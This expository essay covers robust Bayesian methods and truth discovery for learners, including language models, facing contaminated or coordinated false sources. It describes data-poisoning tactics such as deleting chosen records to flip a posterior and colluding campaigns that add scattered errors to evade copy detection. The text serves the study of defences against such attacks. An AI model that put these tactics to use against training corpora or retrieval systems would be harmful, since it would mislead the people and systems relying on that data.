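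With any other loss, somebody has to choose the weight w. Doubling w has the same effect as seeing every observation twice, so an arbitrary w makes the learner's confidence arbitrary. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, stress that w must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its meaning as a probability.

Huber's loss is d²/2 for distances d up to some limit c, and cd − c²/2 beyond it. The slope of a loss measures how hard an observation pulls on the estimate. This pull equals d under the normal likelihood but never exceeds c under Huber's loss. If c is 1, the five bad reports have a combined pull of 5 instead of 100. The posterior then centres on about 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the true value is well inside it.

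Another family of losses replaces the KL divergence with a measure of distance that is less sensitive to improbable observations. The density power divergence, for example, multiplies each observation's usual influence by p_θ(x)^γ, its probability density under the theory raised to a power γ, so an observation that is nearly impossible under the theory has little effect. If γ is 0.5, a report at distance 20 has e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of one at the centre. As γ approaches 0, the method approaches ordinary Bayes.

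Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, analysed posteriors built from general losses. One of their two measures of robustness is the posterior influence function, the rate at which the posterior density at θ changes as a tiny fraction of the data is shifted to a chosen point x₀. Under mild conditions on the prior, this influence is bounded if the pull of an observation is bounded, but it can grow without limit if the pull can, as under the normal likelihood. In this literature, a robust posterior is one on which any single observation has limited influence.

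The other measure is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to move the posterior arbitrarily far. For a normal likelihood with a normal prior, replacing one observation is enough. For a flat prior and a convex, symmetric loss that limits each observation's pull, half the observations must be replaced. A strong prior can make the posterior harder to move, and with a normal prior, even replacing all the data can't move a posterior built from such a loss arbitrarily far. Marusic and colleagues regard the same immunity as a defect in posteriors built from bounded losses, because those posteriors can never show that the data have failed catastrophically.

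Robust methods can also introduce bias when the data are clean. If most waiting times are short and a few are very long, for example, a loss that treats the long ones as errors makes the estimated rate converge to the wrong value. Marusic and colleagues remove this bias with a correction, which requires knowing what clean data look like. A learner trained on text has the same difficulty with surprising reports, since some of them accurately describe unusual events.

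### Giving all the data less weight

A tempered posterior keeps the ordinary likelihood but raises it to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × Π p_θ(xᵢ)^η

If the likelihood is raised to the power η, setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 keeps the learner at its prior. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed this method to fix a failure in which a Bayesian learner chose a wavy curve over the correct flat line. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, learns η from the data by checking how well posteriors built on earlier observations predict later ones. On the flat-line data, it set η to about 0.4 and predicted very well. Putting a prior on η and learning it by Bayes' rule did not work, because the resulting posterior still gave far too much weight to complicated curves.

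Tempering does not correct the error in the bridge example. With a flat prior, every value of η leaves the posterior mean at 1 and only widens the posterior around it. At η = 0.4 the standard deviation is 0.16, so the truth is still more than six standard deviations away. To bring it within two, η would have to be 0.04, which would mean treating 100 reports as four. Marusic and colleagues prove more generally that, in large samples, a single weight on all the data changes the posterior's spread but not its centre.

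Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, give a reason for choosing a particular power. An ordinary Bayesian asks how probable a theory makes exactly these data. A coarsened posterior asks instead how probable it is that the theory would produce data within a distance R of these, where the distance is a KL divergence. The learner rarely knows R, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The answer is then close to a tempered posterior with the power

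1 ÷ (1 + n/α)

so n observations count as n ÷ (1 + n/α), which is nearly n at first but never exceeds α.

Their example is a test of whether a coin is fair. The coin is fair, but small recording errors make heads appear 51% of the time. With enough tosses, an ordinary Bayesian becomes sure that the coin is biased. With α set to 1,250, which allows for errors of about two percentage points, the coarsened posterior still favours fairness however long the record is. If heads appear 56% of the time, the coarsened posterior rejects fairness, as the ordinary one does.

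In the earlier case, X is false and 40% of sources assert it no matter what, so 52% of reports favour X. Those reports diverge by 0.25 nats from what honest sources would produce, so a tolerance set for this much corruption has α = 4. The learner's probability for X then levels off at about 55% instead of rising towards certainty. But with the same tolerance, if every source were honest, the learner would stop at about 96% confidence in the truth, even after a million reports.

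Coarsening therefore reduces the overconfidence but leaves the bias unchanged. At 55%, the learner still leans towards the falsehood. Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) likewise argue, in *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport*, that coarsening does not address the problem that likelihood-based methods aim at the wrong target.

### Recent methods

The likelihood is fragile partly because some theories give zero probability to something that happens. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, repeat an example by Lucien Birgé. The learner assumes that observations are spread evenly between 0 and some unknown θ. Nearly all of them are below 0.1, but on average two fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The theory θ = 0.1 describes almost all the data, but a single observation above 0.1 rules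 it out because the theory gives that observation zero probability.

Rho-posteriors, which Baraud and Birgé introduced in 2020, avoid this by replacing the logarithm of each likelihood ratio r with

ψ(r) = (√r − 1) ÷ (√r + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. For ratios near 1, four times ψ is almost the same as the logarithm. A ratio of 4 gives a third, and a ratio of a million gives only 0.998. For the bridge, the ordinary likelihood favours a length of 1 over the true 0 by 50 nats. On the new scale (multiplied by four), the five bad reports can contribute no more than 20 in total, and the truth wins by about 25.

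The original method compares each theory with its strongest rival, which made it too hard to compute. Khribch and Alquier replace the strongest rival with a weighted average of rivals that favours strong ones, then approximate the result using about as much computation as standard approximate Bayesian methods. They guarantee an upper bound on the average distance between the learner's theories and the true distribution. The bound includes a term that shrinks as data accumulate and a constant term, which is a multiple of the distance between the true distribution and the best available theory.

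The methods so far protect an estimate without saying how much of the data is bad. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, estimate both together with a method they call Hölder–Bayes. It needs no description of the bad data. If every observation came from the theory θ, the average of p_θ(x)^γ over the data would be close to a known value C. If a fifth of the observations are where the theory gives almost no probability, the average falls to about 0.8C. The estimated contamination is therefore roughly

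ε ≈ 1 − (average of p_θ(x)^γ over the data) ÷ C

The method puts a joint posterior on θ and ε, and uses it to list the observations that most deserve inspection.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder–Bayes on two tasks using artificial data with up to 40% contamination. In the regression task, where the bad observations were shifted by six standard deviations, its average estimate of the contamination rate was 39.9% when the true rate was 40%. Its typical prediction error stayed near the unavoidable 1.0, while ordinary Bayes reached 2.60 and a heavy-tailed likelihood 2.32. With no contamination, the Hölder–Bayes estimates were 3.5% in the regression task and 6.1% in the other, so a small estimate is weak evidence of contamination.

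They also added errors to a fifth of the training data in three standard datasets. The method estimated the corrupted share at 20.6% and 20.9% for two datasets about robot arms and 24.0% for one about Californian house prices. The linear model does not fit house prices especially well, and the method can't distinguish a corrupted record from an uncorrupted one that the model fits poorly. On that dataset the average prediction error fell, but the results varied greatly between splits of the data.

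### Plausible wrong values

All of these methods work best when the bad data lie far from the honest data, so a moderate falsehood can bias their estimates more than a large one. Suppose 60 of the 100 sources are honest about the bridge and the other 40 describe it as 1,100 metres long, with the same scatter as the honest sources. The false value is now only two standard deviations from the truth. An ordinary posterior centres on 1,040 metres, with a standard deviation of 5. Huber's loss with c = 1 is hardly better, giving about 1,037 metres with a standard deviation of 7. In a large sample with these proportions, the formula behind Hölder–Bayes (with γ = 0.5 and the scatter known) gives an estimate of 1,035 metres and a contamination of about 15%. If the 40 sources had said 1,250 metres instead, the same formula would have given almost exactly the right length and a contamination of 39%.

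A better method could not fully solve this problem. The same set of reports could be 60% honest reports around 1,000 metres and 40% bad reports around 1,100, or 60% honest reports around 1,040 and 40% bad reports from some other distribution. A learner that knows only that up to 40% of the reports are bad cannot tell these cases apart.

The same argument gives a minimum error for every ε. Two normal distributions with slightly different means overlap almost completely, and someone who controls a fraction ε of the data can fill in the difference so that both cases produce the same distribution of reports. With ε at 5%, this is possible when the means are up to 0.13 standard deviations apart. At that distance, any estimate is wrong by at least half the gap, or about 3 metres for the bridge, in one of the two cases. With ε at 40%, the minimum error is about 48 metres. For small ε, it is roughly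 1.25ε standard deviations, and more data cannot reduce it because both cases produce the same distribution of reports.

Reports that a claim is true or false are harder still to protect. In the running example each report shifts the log-odds by 2 bits one way or the other, so its influence is already limited and there are no outliers to remove. A planted "true" looks exactly like an honest one. Any loss that treats the two answers symmetrically will side with the majority, and the majority is wrong once the sources who always assert a false X exceed 37.5%. A robust loss can change how confident the learner becomes but not which side it takes. (The breakdown point of one half doesn't contradict this. It concerns estimates that can be driven off to infinity, and a campaign is usually content with a much smaller error.)

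### When most of the data are bad

Contamination models normally assume that the contaminated fraction ε is below one half. If only a fifth of the sources are honest, an adversary can divide the other four-fifths equally among four false lengths, each with the same scatter as the honest measurements. The learner then sees five clusters of equal size and has no basis for choosing among them.

It can still return all five. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied this approach, called list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). The learner knows that some fraction of the data is genuine and assumes nothing about the rest. It returns a short list of answers, with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. The smaller the genuine fraction, the longer the list has to be. They also showed that a learner with a small amount of trusted data can use it to pick the right answer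 from the list. For the bridge, one survey accurate to a few metres would be enough, provided the five clusters are further apart than that. This is another use for an anchor, which here only has to choose among the five possibilities left by the untrusted reports.

Listing "true" and "false" as the candidate answers to a single yes-or-no question doesn't help. A list is useful when each candidate covers many questions. If one bloc of sources gives one set of answers to fifty questions and another bloc gives a different set, an anchor on any question where they disagree is also evidence about the other answers.

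### Removing good data

Huber's model adds bad data in a fixed proportion, but an attacker could also mislead a learner by removing good data. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) measured how much an attacker could achieve by deleting or duplicating a few records. They assumed that the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood.

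In one case from Naveiro and colleagues, a regulator uses a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes to decide whether a new home needs work to reduce it. The work costs 2,000 and the expected health cost without it is about 2,188, so the regulator requires it. Deleting seven well-chosen homes from the survey, all in other counties, lowers the estimated health cost to 1,976 and reverses the decision, though the researchers had picked a case fairly close to the threshold. In another test, they deleted 20 of 152 soil samples from beside the river Meuse. The estimated effect of frequent flooding on zinc in the soil fell from 0.42 to 0.05, and the 95% interval, which had been entirely above zero, now included zero. They also found that an attacker can make a posterior much wider while barely moving its centre, which could be used to make a question seem unsettled.

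A robust posterior offers little protection against the deletion of records, because every record that remains is genuine. The attack on the soil data did not simply remove the most extreme samples. A corpus can also lose records selectively without an attacker, as when independent news outlets opt out of web crawling and state media do not. The owner of a dataset can at least run the same calculation as an attacker to find how few deletions would overturn a conclusion.

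### Many priors instead of one

Robust Bayesian methods protect against a bad prior by using a set of priors, since the learner has no good reason to choose one exact number. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (1986), James Berger and Mark Berliner applied Huber's idea to the prior. They consider every prior of the form (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the preferred prior and q can be any distribution, or any distribution of some reasonable shape. The learner updates each prior by Bayes' rule and looks at the range of posterior probabilities for a claim. Peter Walley went further in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), treating the range itself as the learner's state of belief. The lower end is the highest price at which the learner would buy a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true, the upper end is the lowest price at which it would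 sell that bet, and at prices in between it would do neither.

Ordinary evidence narrows such a range. If the preferred prior for X is 50% and ε is 10%, the priors run from 45% to 55%. After seven reports for X and three against, the posteriors run from 99.5% to 99.7%, so the choice of prior no longer matters.

A range of priors for a campaign behaves differently. In the earlier example, every source in a campaign asserts X, and a campaign is equally likely whether or not X is true. The learner starts at even odds on X but can only place the probability of a campaign between 0.1% and 20%. The table gives the two ends of the range.

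| Unanimous reports | Probability of X if a campaign had a prior of 0.1% | Probability of X if a campaign had a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before any evidence, all the priors assign the same probability to X. After twenty unanimous reports, the posteriors for X differ by more than 40 percentage points, because the priors assign different probabilities to the reports coming from a campaign. The posteriors agree again at fifty reports, but only because by then even the prior that made a campaign least likely leads to the conclusion that there is one.

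The range also depends on which possibilities the learner considers. If the learner allows for campaigns that promote only false claims, the lower end after twenty reports drops from 51% to 5%.

A single posterior would not show this range. A learner that assumed a 1% chance of a campaign would assign X a probability of 68% after twenty reports, and a reader could not tell whether that figure came from solid but mixed evidence or from a guess about campaigns. An anchor, such as a measurement that is right 99% of the time, would narrow the range again. If the measurement supported X, every posterior in the set would be between 99.0% and 99.9%.

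### Deciding with a range

A range of probabilities doesn't always determine what to do. Suppose acting on X gains 1 if X is true and loses 4 if it is false, so the expected result is positive only when X is more than 80% probable. After twenty unanimous reports, the expected result could be anywhere from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 0.6.

One rule is to choose the action with the best worst case, which here is doing nothing. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues applies the same principle by using the highest estimate of harm from any theory it considers. The rule is attractive when a mistake would be catastrophic and doing nothing is safe, but much less so when doing nothing also harms people, as when X is a warning that the bridge is about to collapse.

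Worst-case rules can also make a learner unable to learn from testimony. If the set includes a 20% prior probability of a campaign, no number of unanimous reports can raise the lower end of the range above about 75%, so this learner would never act on them, even if there was no campaign. Someone who wanted the learner to ignore a true claim would only have to make a campaign for that claim seem possible.

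Walley preferred a more permissive rule that discards an action only if some alternative is better under every prior in the set. In this example, the rule discards neither acting nor waiting. That may be the right result if the learner can get a measurement before choosing, but someone who has to decide today will need another reason to choose.

### The brittleness theorems

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) bears on how wide the set of priors should be. It reports that Bayesian methods are robust if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, but can be brittle when the data are continuous and the learner knows only finitely many facts about how the data arise. In such cases, two people can use arbitrarily similar models, see the same data, and reach opposite conclusions, and someone can get any conclusion they want by changing a model very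 slightly.

A hundred yes-or-no reports are enough to show how this works, even though they have only finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose 80 of the 100 reports favour X, in some particular order. The theory that X is true and sources are 80% reliable gives that exact sequence a probability of about 2 in 10²². An altered theory could make this one sequence impossible and spread its probability over the others. No feasible experiment could distinguish the two theories, but the observed sequence refutes the altered one. Replacing the original theory with the altered one therefore changes the learner's conclusion from near certainty that X is true to complete certainty that it is false.

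A learner that can defend its prior in detail has good reason to dismiss the altered theory. Like the hypothesis that a coin's tosses had to come out in exactly the observed order, the theory can be constructed only after seeing the data, and a sensible prior gives it almost no weight. Owhadi and colleagues are concerned with learners that can't defend their priors in this way and justify a model only by its being approximately right. Their theorems show that this justification is insufficient if "approximately right" means that the model's probabilities are all close to the true ones.

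Whether the change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The altered theory gives every event almost the same probability as the original does, yet the original is infinitely far from it in KL divergence, because the altered theory rules out something that can happen. Khribch and Alquier describe this mismatch as the obstacle to robust Bayesian inference, because robustness requires stability under changes that barely affect the probability of any event, while the convergence theorems rely on closeness in KL divergence. Freedman's examples of priors that lead a learner away from the truth depend on the same mismatch.

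Another reply is to stop conditioning on the exact data. If the learner records only that 80 of the 100 reports favoured X, about 5 × 10²⁰ different sequences fit the record, so making one of them impossible has a negligible effect on the learner's conclusions. A coarsened posterior applies a similar idea more generally. As before, this stability limits how confident the learner can ever become. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that learning and robustness conflict, because a learner that responds strongly to data must also respond strongly to small errors in its account of the data.

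In the extreme case, the learner excludes no prior. If its probabilities for X run from 0 to 1, they still do after any number of reports, because a prior of exactly 0 or 1 never moves and priors close enough to either end have hardly moved. Excluding only the extremes can still leave a wide range. With priors from 0.1% to 99.9%, the seven-to-three split that took an even-handed learner to 99.6% leaves a range from 20% to almost 100%. A narrower range of priors would be more useful, but the learner needs a reason to adopt one. For the probability of a campaign, the most direct reason would be a record of how often these sources had misled people before.

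## Estimating the reliability of sources

If somebody has checked a source's past claims, it is easy to compile a record of how often the source has misled people. Nobody has done this for most sources, so the learner must judge the sources and the claims from the same reports. Each judgment can help with the other, because a source that agrees with well-supported claims is probably reliable, and a claim that reliable sources make is probably true.

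### Guess, score, reweight, repeat

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this circular problem into a procedure for estimating how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the patients' true conditions. Their model gives each source a table with the probability of every answer for every possible truth. In the simplest version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, each source has a single probability r of being right. A source's answer then multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by r ÷ (1 − r), so it has a weight of log₂(r ÷ (1 − r)) bits.

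Suppose five sources answer eight yes-or-no questions.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
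| 8 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

1. Guess the truths. The majority answer is a reasonable start.
2. Score the sources. A and B agree with the majority on seven questions, and C, D and E on six. To avoid scores of exactly 0 or 1, add one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each record. This gives A and B a reliability of 0.8 and the others 0.7.
3. Reweight. A and B now have a weight of 2 bits each, and the others 1.22. On question 8, "yes" has 4 bits and "no" has 3.67, so the guess changes to "yes".
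4. Repeat. With the new answer to question 8, A and B score 0.9 and the others 0.6. The odds in favour of "yes" rise to 24 to 1. No other guess changes, so the procedure stops.

The full algorithm, an example of expectation–maximization (EM), uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. Dawid and Skene describe it as a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the data most probable. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, 2023) note that it often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Their Bayesian version avoids this with a prior equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct.

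On question 8, two sources outweighed three because the two had better records on the other seven questions. Minimizing a robust loss that treats the two answers symmetrically would have given the majority's answer.

### Four sources that share five falsehoods

Suppose seven sources answer twenty yes-or-no questions. Three are honest, and each makes two mistakes, all on different questions. The other four belong to a campaign. They answer fifteen questions correctly and give the same false answers to the other five, which the honest sources get right.

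| | Actual accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each campaign source | 75% | 20 of 20 | 95% |
| Each honest source | 90% | 13 of 20 | 64% |

The campaign has a four-to-three majority on its five questions, so the algorithm accepts its answers and lowers its reliability estimates for the honest sources because they disagree. Further rounds do not change this result. If every source had a reliability of 0.8, the odds in favour of each falsehood would be 4 to 1, but with the estimated reliabilities they are about 36,000 to 1.

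A better search for the most probable answers would not help. An exact Bayesian would still favour the campaign's five answers over the true ones, by about 850 million to one, if it treated errors as independent and started with every reliability from 0 to 1 equally probable.

### When agreement reveals reliability

If errors are independent, three sources are enough to determine reliability without knowing a single true answer. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

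2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 82% of questions over a long record, and each agrees with C on 66%. The left-hand sides of the equations are then 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32. Multiplying the two equations that contain A and dividing by the third gives (2r − 1)² = 0.64, so A's reliability is either 0.9 or 0.1. The same method gives 0.9 or 0.1 for B and 0.7 or 0.3 for C.

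The data cannot show which of two opposite solutions is correct. If every source were wrong as often as we think it is right, and every true answer were the opposite of what we think, the reports would look exactly the same. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ways to exclude the reversed solution. One can assume that every source is right at least half the time, that the sources are on average, or that one particular source is. An anchor that settles enough of the answers also excludes the reversed solution.

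All three of these assumptions hold in the seven-source example, since even the campaign's sources are right 75% of the time. But the example violates independence given the truth, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. A learner with a long enough record could detect the violation. An honest source's agreement with two campaign sources implies a reliability of 65%, while its agreement with the other two honest sources implies 89%. If errors were independent, the two figures would match. But the mismatch does not show which group shares its errors, because three sources with a common misconception on five questions would produce it too.

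The simple model also assumes that a source is equally reliable on every question. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) objects that some questions are harder than others, and that on some of them every worker is close to guessing. A campaign is a worse case, because its members are reliable except on the questions that matter to them. The majority therefore has to be right more often than not on the kind of claim in dispute, not just overall.

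### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Sources that copy one another tend to share mistakes, and *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this to detect copying. Most questions have one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will seldom give the same false answer, though they will often agree on the true one.

Let ε be the probability that a source is wrong, n the number of possible false answers, and c the probability that a copier takes a given answer from the other source. Two independent sources give the same false answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n. With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100, each shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by 400, each shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5. On yes-or-no questions,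 which have only one wrong answer, a shared false answer multiplies the odds by only 4.2.

The learner doesn't know at first which shared answers are false, so the method estimates truths, reliabilities and copying in turn, and gives less weight to answers that are probably copies. In the seven-source example, the campaign's members never disagree, so even before the learner knows any answers, the probability of copying between two of them rises from a prior of 20% to 99%. Their four votes then count as about 1.3, compared with 2.9 for the three honest sources, so the method chooses the true answers.

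The campaign can easily avoid this by having each member also make two scattered mistakes. Pairs of campaign sources then agree exactly as often as pairs of honest ones, and the campaign wins by 3.7 votes to 2.9.

Dong and colleagues tested a method that estimates each source's accuracy and allows for copying between sources. They used the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books. For 100 books that they checked against the covers, simple voting was right 71% of the time, compared with 79% when they estimated each store's accuracy, 83% when they allowed for copying, and 87% when they did both. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, estimating accuracy without allowing for copying did worse than simple voting, because copied sources gained credit for agreeing with their own copies.

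### Trust scores for 119 million pages

Computer scientists call this joint estimation truth discovery. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied it to the web. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion statements of facts such as a person's nationality from more than two billion pages. They then scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites by the estimated probability that the facts stated there were correct.

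The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, which caused much of the difficulty. In an illustrative example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but because of extraction errors, the programs report each nationality twelve times. If a model treats every combination of page and program as a separate source, the two nationalities are tied. The Google model estimates the reliability of pages and programs separately. Because three of the programs mostly agree with one another, it can attribute many of the Kenyan results to errors by the other two.

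The researchers examined 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9, checking ten facts from each, and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, off the site's main topic or badly extracted, not because they were false. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank (Google's link-based measure of a page's importance) above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

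In the default version, every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8. Setting the starting values from checks against Freebase, a public database of facts, cut the mean squared error of the model's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. This probably overstates the benefit, since Freebase also supplied more than half of the answers used in the test. The system had no defence against sites that copy their data from others. This was a known problem, but existing methods for detecting copying could not yet handle billions of sources.

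### Judges and readers that are language models

Developers now often use language models as judges of other models' output, and combine several judges hoping that their errors will cancel. The Dawid–Skene algorithm is an obvious way to combine their judgments. Kohli found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and tried the algorithm on the same data. It was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On three other datasets it did about as well as the majority vote or slightly better. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, hardly helped either.

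*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods that assume independence can keep failing however many judges are added, even when each judge is better than chance. In the paper's example, the judges vote almost independently when the right answer is "no". When it is "yes", they herd together, usually around "yes" but sometimes around "no". A method that assumes independence treats herding around "no" as overwhelming evidence for "no". If the method instead accounts for this pattern, it can treat the herding itself as a sign that the answer is "yes", and its error rate falls to zero as judges are added. The paper also reports that its dependence-aware approach outperformed the classical methods on three real tasks, including detecting toxic text.

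A judge's reliability can also vary by dimension. For example, the best judge of a summary's coherence may be among the worst judges of its relevance. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates a separate reliability for each judge on each dimension, using only the judges' ratings, and lets ratings on one dimension inform related ones. On three benchmarks, its scores agreed with human ratings better than those from the other ways of averaging, including Dawid–Skene, which has to estimate many more parameters from the same few hundred items. But the model assumes that judges err independently once an item's quality is fixed.

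Other systems estimate the reliability of the documents a language model reads. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a set of test questions using each source's documents separately. They then alternate between choosing answers by a vote weighted by the sources' reliability scores and updating those scores based on the chosen answers. In simulations with nine sources, some right 90% of the time and others only 10%, this method was much more accurate than simple voting when the unreliable sources outnumbered the reliable ones. It would still fail if most of the sources gave the same false answers.

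Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real people, with Google News as the source of evidence. It estimated that 17.5% of 388 claims by one politician were true, compared with the 16.5% found by fact-checkers. For an account on X that posted breaking news, the estimate was 66% and the actual figure was 74%. The politicians' claims were an easy case because fact-checkers had already reviewed them, and the news results may have included their verdicts.

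A designer can avoid the circularity by fixing the scores in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns 0.95 to peer-reviewed work, 0.75 to established news, 0.50 to blogs and 0.30 to AI-generated text, and multiplies each document's relevance by its score. A campaign can't raise its sources' scores by making them agree with each other, though it can try to publish in a higher-scoring category. The scores' accuracy also depends on the designer's assumptions, and the scores ignore differences between sources in the same category.

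### Distrusting a source because it disagrees

All of these methods lower a source's score when it contradicts what the learner takes to be true. Philosophers have debated whether that is reasonable. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a witness who is either reliable, and always tells the truth, or unreliable, and affirms the claim with some probability a whether or not it is true. If the claim has a prior of h and reliability a prior of ρ, then after the witness affirms the claim

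probability that the witness is reliable = hρ ÷ (hρ + a(1 − ρ))

One report lowers trust in the witness below ρ whenever h is lower than a. Suppose h is 20% and ρ and a are both 50%. One report then raises the probability of the claim to 43% and lowers trust in the witness to 29%. If a second independent witness agrees, the probability of the claim rises to 69% and trust in each witness recovers to 46%. A third raises them to 87% and 58%, so trust in each witness is then higher than the initial 50%.

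In this model, learners who judge sources by their own beliefs remain open to correction, since every report still raises the probability of the claim. This is because the learner takes into account that the witness is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true.

A learner can entrench an error if it ignores the connection between its belief in a claim and its trust in the source. Suppose it gives claim X a probability of 20%. It also gives a 70% chance that the source is honest and right 80% of the time, and a 30% chance that the source is deceitful and wrong 80% of the time. The source then makes eight separate reports, all for X. An exact Bayesian raises the probability of X to 37%. Another learner stores only its current probability for X and its current trust in the source, and treats them as unrelated when the next report arrives. It therefore counts its prior belief about X as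 new evidence against the source with every report. Its distrust of the source and its disbelief in X reinforce each other, and after eight reports it gives X a probability of 0.2%.

Exact reasoning can also make people disagree more, as with the two newspaper readers. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), worked out when this can happen. If the evidence depends only on the disputed claim, two Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods must change their beliefs in the same direction. They can change them in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as whether the source is honest. In an experiment, people's beliefs tended to change in the direction the theory predicted.

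Even if both people reason well, at least one of them is moving away from the truth. In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow simulated agents that reasoned well but had to estimate the quality of their evidence, by comparing reports either with later outcomes or with what they already expected. Misjudging the quality made the agents' beliefs less accurate, and under some conditions no strategy helped. The advantage of using outcomes is that they can show that the learner is wrong, as well as the source.

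### Earning trust on easy claims

A source can build a good record on claims it has no reason to lie about and then lie about one that matters. Suppose it answers 100 easy questions correctly. If the learner adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to the record, it estimates the source's reliability at 101/102, so the source's next report multiplies the odds by 101. Three honest sources that each answered 80 of 100 harder questions correctly multiply the odds by about 3.9 each, or about 57 together, so the dishonest source outweighs all three combined.

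Real sites can score highly by stating trivial facts, even if their owners aren't trying to raise the score. Of the 100 high-scoring websites that the Google researchers checked, 12 had too few nontrivial facts. One example is a site about Hindi films, where most of the facts are that a film is in Hindi. The researchers suggested giving such facts less weight.

Dong and colleagues ran simulations in 2009 to test how many colluding sources it takes to falsify facts when an algorithm looks for copying. Four colluding sources that were otherwise accurate could falsify one fact against 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. Falsifying five facts took more than 700 such colluders, because copying is easier to detect when sources share several falsehoods. Colluders that copied only half their answers and were often wrong elsewhere did better, and fewer than about 100 of them could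 falsify fifty facts.

A reliable source can also suddenly become unreliable without having planned to. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a hacked account, which would keep its good score until the next update. More frequent updates would limit the damage from a hacked account that keeps posting falsehoods, but not from a source that needs to lie only once.

The learner can protect itself by allowing in advance for the possibility that a source has been building credibility for a lie about X. As with a possible campaign, a 1% chance of this means that the source's report can multiply the odds of X by at most about 100, however long its record. The record doesn't reduce the 1%, because a patient liar and an honest source would have behaved identically so far. A more useful record would cover earlier claims on which the source had as much to gain by lying and which anchors have since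 settled.

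## How language models weigh their sources

Methods that estimate how reliable sources are need each report to be labeled with its source. Ordinary pretraining text mostly lacks these labels. The model receives an article without its web address and has to infer from the style whether it came from an encyclopedia or a forum.

### Learning to trust a label

When text does carry a label, a model can learn to absorb more from a source whose earlier statements were useful. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text. Definitions stated who an alias was, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the same aliases, such as that xyz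 was a queen. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that always contradicted them.

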